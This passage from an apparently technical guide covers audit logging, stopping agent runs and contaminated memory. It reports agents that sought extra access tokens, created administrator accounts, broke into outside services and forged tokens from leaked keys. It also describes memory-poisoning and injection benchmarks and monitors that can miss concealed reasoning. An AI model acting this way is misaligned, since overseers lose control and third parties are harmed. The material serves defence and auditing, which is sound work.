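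A snapshot doesn't show what the agent read either, because it leaves out mounted storage. If the storage service keeps old versions of each file, and the harness records which version was current when the run started, the auditor can open the contract as it was then. Without old versions, she can open only the current one, which the supplier may have amended since the run. The access log would still show that the agent read `denby.pdf`, but not whether the file contained a hidden instruction at the time.

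### Linking the entries with hashes

Developers can make a log tamper-evident, so that later changes show up. The usual method goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs. It uses a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any text into a short code. In practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same code. The hash stored with each event covers that event and the previous hash:

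h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th event, || joins two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. With three events from the contract run, and invented four-character hashes in place of the much longer real ones, the log looks like this:

```
e1  10:05  run extract_tables.py       h1 = H(h0   || e1) = 7f3a
e2  10:12  query payment totals, 2025  h2 = H(7f3a || e2) = c09e
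e3  10:31  run build_pages.py          h3 = H(c09e || e3) = 41d8
```

Suppose someone later changes "2025" to "2024" in the second event. An auditor who recomputes h2 gets a different code, say b552, which doesn't match the stored c09e. If the forger replaces c09e with b552, the third line no longer matches, because 41d8 depends on the old value. But the formula isn't secret, so a forger with write access can recompute h3 as well and make the whole log consistent again. The auditor can then detect the forgery only if she has a copy of h3 that the forger couldn't change:

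| What someone does | Checking the log alone | Checking against an outside copy of h3 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits e2 only | Detected | Detected |
| Edits e2 and recomputes h2 and h3 | Not detected | Detected |
| Deletes e3 and h3 | Not detected | Detected |
| Has the harness record a false e2 during the run | Not detected | Not detected |
| Stops the harness from recording e2 at all | Not detected | Not detected |

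An outside copy protects only the events that came before it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a defence for robots controlled by language models, notes that the interval between copies determines how much recent history can be lost without immediate detection. If the harness sends out the latest hash every hour on the hour, an attacker who gets in at 10:40 can remove all three events above. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems make a copy after every privileged action.

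Who holds the copy also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs an append-only log, others still have to trust the operator. A hash in the company's own database might satisfy its auditor, but a supplier's lawyer would want one from an outside time-stamping service.

### When the harness writes a false log

The errors in the last two rows of the table are the hardest to deal with, because the harness creates them before it computes any hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system, guarantees the integrity of the events it records but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

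In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then made its harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a made-up sentence in another 14. All 28 logs still passed the chain's integrity check. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness.

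Harnesses can also leave gaps in their records without an attacker's involvement. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps for this or a similar reason. But among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found only 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

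Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, one model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37%.

A second record, written by something other than the harness, worked far better. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another where the harness starts programs and changes files. A program then compared their combined record with the harness's log, treating anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as a fabrication or a change. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

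Both recorders were necessary. In one experiment, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed and wrote the same false result in its log. The false result also appeared in the record of model traffic. But the other recorder had saved the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

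The comparison doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes, since it has no second record to compare them with. It also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the recorders, unless the model provider keeps its own copy of the calls. In this study the provider did, and all 708 copies matched. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a run with a two-day pause.

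The payment tool, the storage service, the mail gateway and the company's login system each already keep a log of what the contract agent does, separate from the harness's own record. The developer only has to make sure that the harness's account can't change those logs, and that every entry includes the run's identifier so that an auditor can match them.

### Audit against privacy

The records that best explain a run often contain the most private data. Anthropic's original containers held customers' data, for example, which in effect kept its engineers from debugging stuck sessions. Moving the log out of the container lets someone follow the events without opening the customer's files, but the log includes tool results, which may contain text from those files. Anthropic keeps a session's history unless the customer deletes the session, and deleting it also removes the evidence.

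A complete log of the contract agent's run copies much of what the model read, including prices and payment totals. If every engineer who fixes bugs can open the log, more people can see the prices there than in the document store.

The developer can reduce this problem by separating facts about an event from its contents. An engineer can usually find a fault from the time, the tool, the file's identifier and the error code. The contents can stay encrypted, and *Agent Flight Recorder* lets an operator disclose them for one event at a time. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict.

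A system can delete the contents of old events without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, computes its chain from a hash of each event's contents rather than from the encrypted contents. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents and leaves the row. An auditor can still prove that a payment query took place and that the system allowed it, but can't see what the query returned.

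The remaining hash may still reveal information about the erased contents. If the contents were only a payment total below ten million pounds, someone could use a computer to hash every whole-pound amount in seconds and find the one that matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the contents before hashing them and erasing that value along with the contents.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

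The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to *Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it leaves the choice of events open, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

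Deployers, the organisations that use such a system, must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers, who develop the system or put it on the market. Both duties apply unless other law, especially data protection law, requires something different, so a company can't use the Act to justify keeping personal data indefinitely.

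None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

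An agent that compares supplier contracts probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that ranks job applicants generally is. The developer of the contract agent should still keep her logs for more than six months, because a supplier may not discover a leak until the next negotiation.

### A disputed page in the contract report

Suppose the contract report includes a separate page for each supplier, and the harness emails each page to its supplier once the manager approves it. The agent runs in March. In June, Harlow complains that Denby, a competitor, knows how much the company paid Harlow last year. The manager insists that the page she approved for Denby did not include that figure.

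The auditor collects the entries for run 417 from five writers:

| Time | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:12 | Payment tool | Run 417 requested 2025 totals for 130 suppliers, using its own read-only token |
| Monday 10:31 | Harness | The model wrote and ran `build_pages.py` |
| Monday 10:40 | Inspection program | Accepted and stored Denby's page, hash 5c1e |
| Wednesday 13:58 | Approval service | The manager's account approved the page with hash 5c1e |
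| Wednesday 14:06 | Mail gateway | Delivered a file with hash 5c1e to Denby |

The stored page has the same hash, so Denby received exactly the page that the manager's account approved, and that page includes Harlow's total. Either the manager has forgotten the total or never noticed it, or somebody else used her account. The records can't establish which of these happened, although the login system may show which computer the approval came from.

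The query itself was authorised, because Harlow was on the list of permitted suppliers. The inspection program searched Denby's page for other suppliers' totals, but only for exact amounts, and the script had rounded them to the nearest thousand.

The auditor still has to find out why the figure was there. Denby may have planted an instruction in its contract, or the agent may have made a mistake. The session log contains the full script, because the model wrote it in a tool call. The script selected every account number that began with 210, which matched both Denby's (210) and Harlow's (2104). The developer runs the script again in a fresh sandbox, with the same package version and the same totals, and gets the same two rows on Denby's page.

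This shows that the faulty script was enough to cause the leak, but an injected instruction could have led the model to write the fault deliberately. So the auditor reads everything the model received before 10:31 and finds only tables of prices and dates, with no text that resembles an instruction. She also opens the March version of Denby's contract from the document store and finds nothing hidden in it. An accidental error is now by far the most likely explanation, though no record can prove why the model wrote that line. If the store had kept no versions and Denby had amended its contract in April, she would have had only the harness's log to rule out a planted instruction.

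## Stopping a run and removing what it left behind

The auditor who investigated Harlow's complaint studied a run that had ended months earlier. If the company suspects a leak while the agent is still working, somebody has to stop the agent first. This can be difficult because developers build long-running agents to survive interruptions.

### Why destroying the sandbox may not stop the agent

When the contract agent's sandbox crashes, a durable harness reports an error to the model, sets up a new sandbox and continues the run. An operator who destroys the sandbox on purpose causes the same error. Unless she also orders the harness to stop, it can't distinguish her action from a crash, and it may replace the sandbox within seconds and let the agent continue.

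This argument depends on the harness running separately from the agent's code and being able to create sandboxes by itself. The simpler layout, where the harness shares a container with the agent's code, has the advantage that destroying the container also ends the loop, provided nothing restarts it.

The argument is strongest for a paused run. While the contract agent waits for the manager, it has no sandbox and no running program, so an operator looking for something to shut down finds nothing and may conclude that the agent has already stopped. But the request for approval is still open, and the report will go out when the manager approves it on Wednesday unless the operator cancels the request.

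If a run uses several sandboxes, destroying one leaves the others running, and the harness can send them the remaining work. Destroying all of them stops the run only if the harness can't create another and the operator's list of sandboxes is complete. Such lists often have gaps. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind its July incident by 23 July, but it found another little-used version and shut that down on 29 July.

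Killing the harness doesn't end a run if the harness restarts automatically. Many companies run a supervisor program that starts a new harness when the old one disappears, and the new one continues from the log. To prevent this, the operator has to record the cancellation in the store that a new harness reads, and every harness has to check for it before each model call and tool call. OpenAI did something similar in July when it stopped the active runs of the evaluation involved and made any later attempt to run that evaluation fail.

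Durability conflicts with containment when a system saves an agent's work but not the order to stop the agent, because the system may resume the run after a crash. The stop order therefore has to survive the same crashes as the run.

### Five acts that people call stopping

A button labelled "stop" could do any of the following:

| Act | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the loop | New model calls and tool calls | Programs already running in the sandbox, valid tokens, the option to resume |
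| Destroying the sandbox | Its programs and unsaved files | The loop, tools outside the sandbox, mounted storage |
| Cancelling the run | Resumption, retries and restarts | Programs that nobody has killed, tokens already issued |
| Withdrawing its authority | Further use of the company's services | Running code, data the agent has already copied |
| Deleting or quarantining its saved state | Reuse by later runs | Copies elsewhere, effects on outside services |

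To quarantine saved state means to keep it where investigators can read it but no agent can load it.

Pausing the loop does not stop a script the model has already started. A script that opens four hundred contracts, for example, keeps running while the harness waits.

### The order for the contract agent

Suppose that at 10:20 on Monday, the network log shows the table-extraction package repeatedly trying to contact an unknown address. The empty allowlist blocks these attempts, but the developer doesn't know what else the package has done. She takes these steps:

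1. **Pause the loop and freeze the microVM.** The harness makes no more calls, and the package stops running while its memory stays intact.
2. **Withdraw the run's authority.** She revokes the payment token and the storage account's permission to read contracts.
3. **Copy the evidence.** This includes the microVM's disk and memory, the session log, and the version number of each contract. She puts the copies where no agent can read or change them.
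4. **Cancel the run.** The harness's database records the cancellation, and any pending approval becomes void.
5. **Destroy the sandbox.**
6. **Quarantine the saved state.** No later run may load the workspace, any notes, or the image in which she saved the installed package. She deletes them when the investigation is over.

If she destroyed the sandbox first, the harness would start another from the same image, with the same package in it. She would also lose the contents of the package's memory, which may include code that was never in a file.

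If she cancelled the run first, the harness might begin its normal clean-up and delete the sandbox before she could copy it. Clean-up can also affect later runs. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, closing a sandbox session triggers a step that writes memory files, which are notes that later runs can read. If the agent keeps those files in storage outside the sandbox, an orderly shutdown could save a planted instruction in them, and the next run could treat it as advice.

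Deleting the saved state first would destroy evidence, and a harness that was still running could write the same state again.

There is a good case for withdrawing an agent's authority before pausing its loop, especially if the agent is in the middle of sending money. But a model that is still running will then get authentication errors, and one agent in Anthropic's incident log reacted to such an error by searching for other access tokens. A developer who can do both within seconds should therefore pause the loop first.

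OpenAI followed roughly this order in July. It stopped the active evaluations, then preserved and removed files its agents had placed on an outside service. It also wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

None of these steps recalls an email or reverses a payment. The developer still needs records from outside services to find out what the agent did before she stopped it.

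### How one run affects the next

A cancelled run can still affect later ones through what it leaves behind. It may have planted a file in a shared folder, or changed a program that the next run will load from a snapshot. For example, every sandbox that starts from the contract developer's saved image contains the suspect package.

Shared services can carry material between runs too. On 19 July, during OpenAI's incident, agents in a separate evaluation found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package mirror's cache. They used these to create a new administrator token, which the mirror accepted. The later agents ran on a different model and didn't need any program from the earlier runs to still be running. Revoking the earlier agents' tokens wouldn't have been enough, because anyone with the signing key could make more.

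Companies that train models also have to consider behavior the model learned during a run, because deleting files doesn't remove it. Agents that improvised ways to communicate during training sometimes received rewards for the results, and OpenAI thinks this made the model more likely to do the same again.

Memory files are the most direct carrier, because their purpose is to influence later runs.

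### OpenAI's memory files

The memory feature in OpenAI's Agents SDK lays out its files like this:

```
workspace/
  sessions/               record of each run
  memories/
    memory_summary.md     added to the model's input when a run starts
    MEMORY.md             searched when earlier work looks relevant
    raw_memories/         notes extracted from individual runs
    rollout_summaries/    summaries opened for more detail
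    skills/
```

When a session closes, the software extracts summaries and raw notes from the conversation, then combines the raw notes into `MEMORY.md` and `memory_summary.md`. A later run can read these files if it uses the same sandbox, starts from a snapshot, or mounts storage that contains them. A planted instruction is most powerful in `memory_summary.md`, because every run that reads memory receives that file, whether or not it is relevant.

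OpenAI lets developers switch off either half of this process. In read-only mode, the agent uses existing notes but the software generates no new ones after the run, so earlier contamination can affect the run but the run can't spread its own through new notes. In generate-only mode, the run produces notes without using old ones, so it avoids contamination from old notes but can pass on its own through the new ones.

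"Read-only" here refers to the generation of notes, not file permissions. A separate OpenAI setting disables live updates, in which the agent corrects its notes during a run. Even with both restrictions, code in the sandbox may be able to edit the files unless the developer also mounts them read-only.

The two modes are useful together. An agent that reads suppliers' documents can run in generate-only mode and put its notes in a separate directory. A person then reviews the notes, and later runs can load the accepted ones in read-only mode. The review takes staff time and depends on the reviewer recognising bad notes.

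### An experiment on contaminated memory

A bad note can look reasonable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details as a supplier preference but leaves out the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to the obsolete account.

The researchers built 310 cases of this kind from office work, daily life, programming and science. They ran each one on 24 configurations, which combined two agent harnesses, four memory systems and three models. Each case had up to three stages:

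- **Write.** During an ordinary task, the agent encounters the attacker's content in a file or an instruction, and may save it.
- **Execute.** In a later session, a user asks for something harmless. The attack succeeds if the agent recalls the content, follows it and causes the harm defined for that case.
- **Forget.** Starting from another copy of the same contaminated memory, the agent receives a neutral prompt to repair it. It succeeds only if it removes or neutralises the bad content and keeps every good note that the case requires.

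The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of all cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. The agents repaired their memory in 56.1% of the cases where the content had persisted. Repair success differed by up to 41.3 percentage points between a harness's own memory and an alternative, compared with up to 16.1 points for the success of the whole attack.

These percentages don't measure how often agents suffer such attacks in ordinary use, because the attacker's content always reached the agent and the researchers wrote later tasks that might bring that content back up. A model also judged most of the outcomes, though it agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample. The repair result is still a good reason not to rely on a contaminated agent to clean its own notes.

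Waiting doesn't make a planted memory harmless either. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a planted memory stayed unused until the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as health or tax, then caused the agent to send out private data. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack was about as effective after 100 harmless sessions as after none.

Bad notes can also lead to new ones. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted one malicious instruction into one tool result and followed it through later sessions on five memory systems. They distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original bad entry, from propagation, in which later sessions write new entries containing the instruction. For example, an agent that follows a bad note may save a record of having done so. An operator who deletes only the original entry would leave the new ones in place. All five systems were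 vulnerable, to different degrees.

Other results are more encouraging. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that contaminated memory misled most of the models it tested, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant. For *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), Santos de Moura and Güler wrote malicious project files that encouraged coding agents to leave out security checks. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. But some agents that flagged the file as an attack still produced vulnerable code, so a warning from the agent doesn't mean its work is safe. The effect of contaminated memory evidently depends on the model and on what the planted text is meant to achieve.

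### Defences at three stages

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences against contaminated memory by when they act. Some check a note before the agent stores it, for instance by recording its source. Others filter what the agent retrieves, and a third group checks a memory just before it affects a decision.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that memories written from tool results or from other agents corrupted behaviour more than those written from a user's input. A note that the contract agent bases on a supplier's PDF therefore needs more scrutiny than one based on the manager's comments.

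*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) compared several defences over 2,520 attack runs. In every run, whichever defence was in place, a document led the agent to save a malicious rule. After two harmless sessions, the agent received a request meant to trigger the rule. The attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time when a model screened the retrieved documents. The rate fell to 11.1% with a "memory sandbox", the only condition in which the agent couldn't recall its stored facts.

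Cutting off recall gave the strongest result, but it also removes much of the benefit of memory. The contract agent can work without recall, so its developer turns that feature off. If the manager's comments contain a lesson for future reports, the developer adds it to the agent's instructions herself.

### Restoring a clean snapshot or starting from nothing

After stopping a suspect run, the company usually still wants the work done. It can restore a snapshot from before the problem or build a new workspace from the manifest and the original sources.

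Restoring a snapshot keeps the work the agent had finished when the snapshot was taken, along with its installed programs and any useful notes, but loses everything later. The main difficulty is knowing that the snapshot is clean. In the contract example, the developer saved the package in an image before she mounted any contracts, so an image from well before the 10:20 alarm still contains it. An operator who assumes that contamination began with the first alarm may restore that image, including the package that caused the alarm.

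Starting from nothing avoids this uncertainty about old workspaces, but it loses the extracted tables, corrections and notes. It also leaves the original sources unchanged, so if the trouble came from a hidden instruction in Harlow's contract, the new run will read it again. A contaminated shared service also stays contaminated. The developer therefore has to find and remove the cause before either kind of restart.

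She therefore copies the evidence before destroying anything. The old workspace may show when a file first changed, and so how far back she must go for a clean snapshot. The package's memory may reveal what it was looking for. Without this evidence, she could only guess which snapshot was safe, and she couldn't tell Harlow whether its prices had leaked. OpenAI kept the storage of its compromised package mirror when it took the mirror offline on 5 July. It later used files preserved from an outside account to connect its own incident with the one at Hugging Face.

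Preserved evidence is also a risk because it may contain live keys, confidential prices and the malicious instruction. An investigator who asks an ordinary agent to summarise the quarantined files could restart the attack. The agent she uses for this should have no network access or memory.

The contract agent's work is quick to repeat, so the developer replaces the package with a version she trusts and starts from scratch. After a longer job, she could look for a clean snapshot, or copy out the results and check them separately.

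### OpenAI's rules for halting a run

Operators must decide to stop a run before they can follow the right order of steps, and people hesitate when the alarm may be false. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network scanning in its research environment. Staff traced the scanning to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The break-in at Hugging Face followed two weeks later.

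OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a stricter procedure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity.

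If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue. In June, the staff knew the scanning was real but judged that the test could continue.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for results) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it covers all tool use.

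Even if everyone meets the targets, up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. The procedure also depends on people responding when paged. In its later incident report, OpenAI says it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if they don't respond soon, and on tools that can halt every run of a given type at once. The company also claims, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though staff would still have had to act on the alert.

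The monitor may also miss a model that hides its aims. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew about this and had designed its training to reduce the risk. Checking the agent's actions as well gives some protection, since a forbidden connection is visible whatever the model writes.

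### The cost of false alarms

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Its announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which could matter more. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Staff would receive about ten false alarms for each real one. If every alarm they can't explain within half an hour stops a large training run, expensive machines sit idle. And if most alarms are false, staff may dismiss them too quickly, as users do with permission prompts.

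OpenAI used a different arrangement for an earlier internal model that worked on tasks for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session immediately and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. Pausing before investigating gives an attack less time, but each false alarm interrupts someone's work.

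If the harness can save durable state and resume a run without losing work, a false alarm delays the contract agent only while someone checks it. Its developer can therefore have the harness pause automatically after any attempt to contact a blocked address, and require a person to restart it. The company's invoice-paying agent needs a more careful rule, because a pause between sending a payment and recording it could leave the payment's status unclear. Its harness should refuse new payments at once, but finish recording any that the bank has already accepted.
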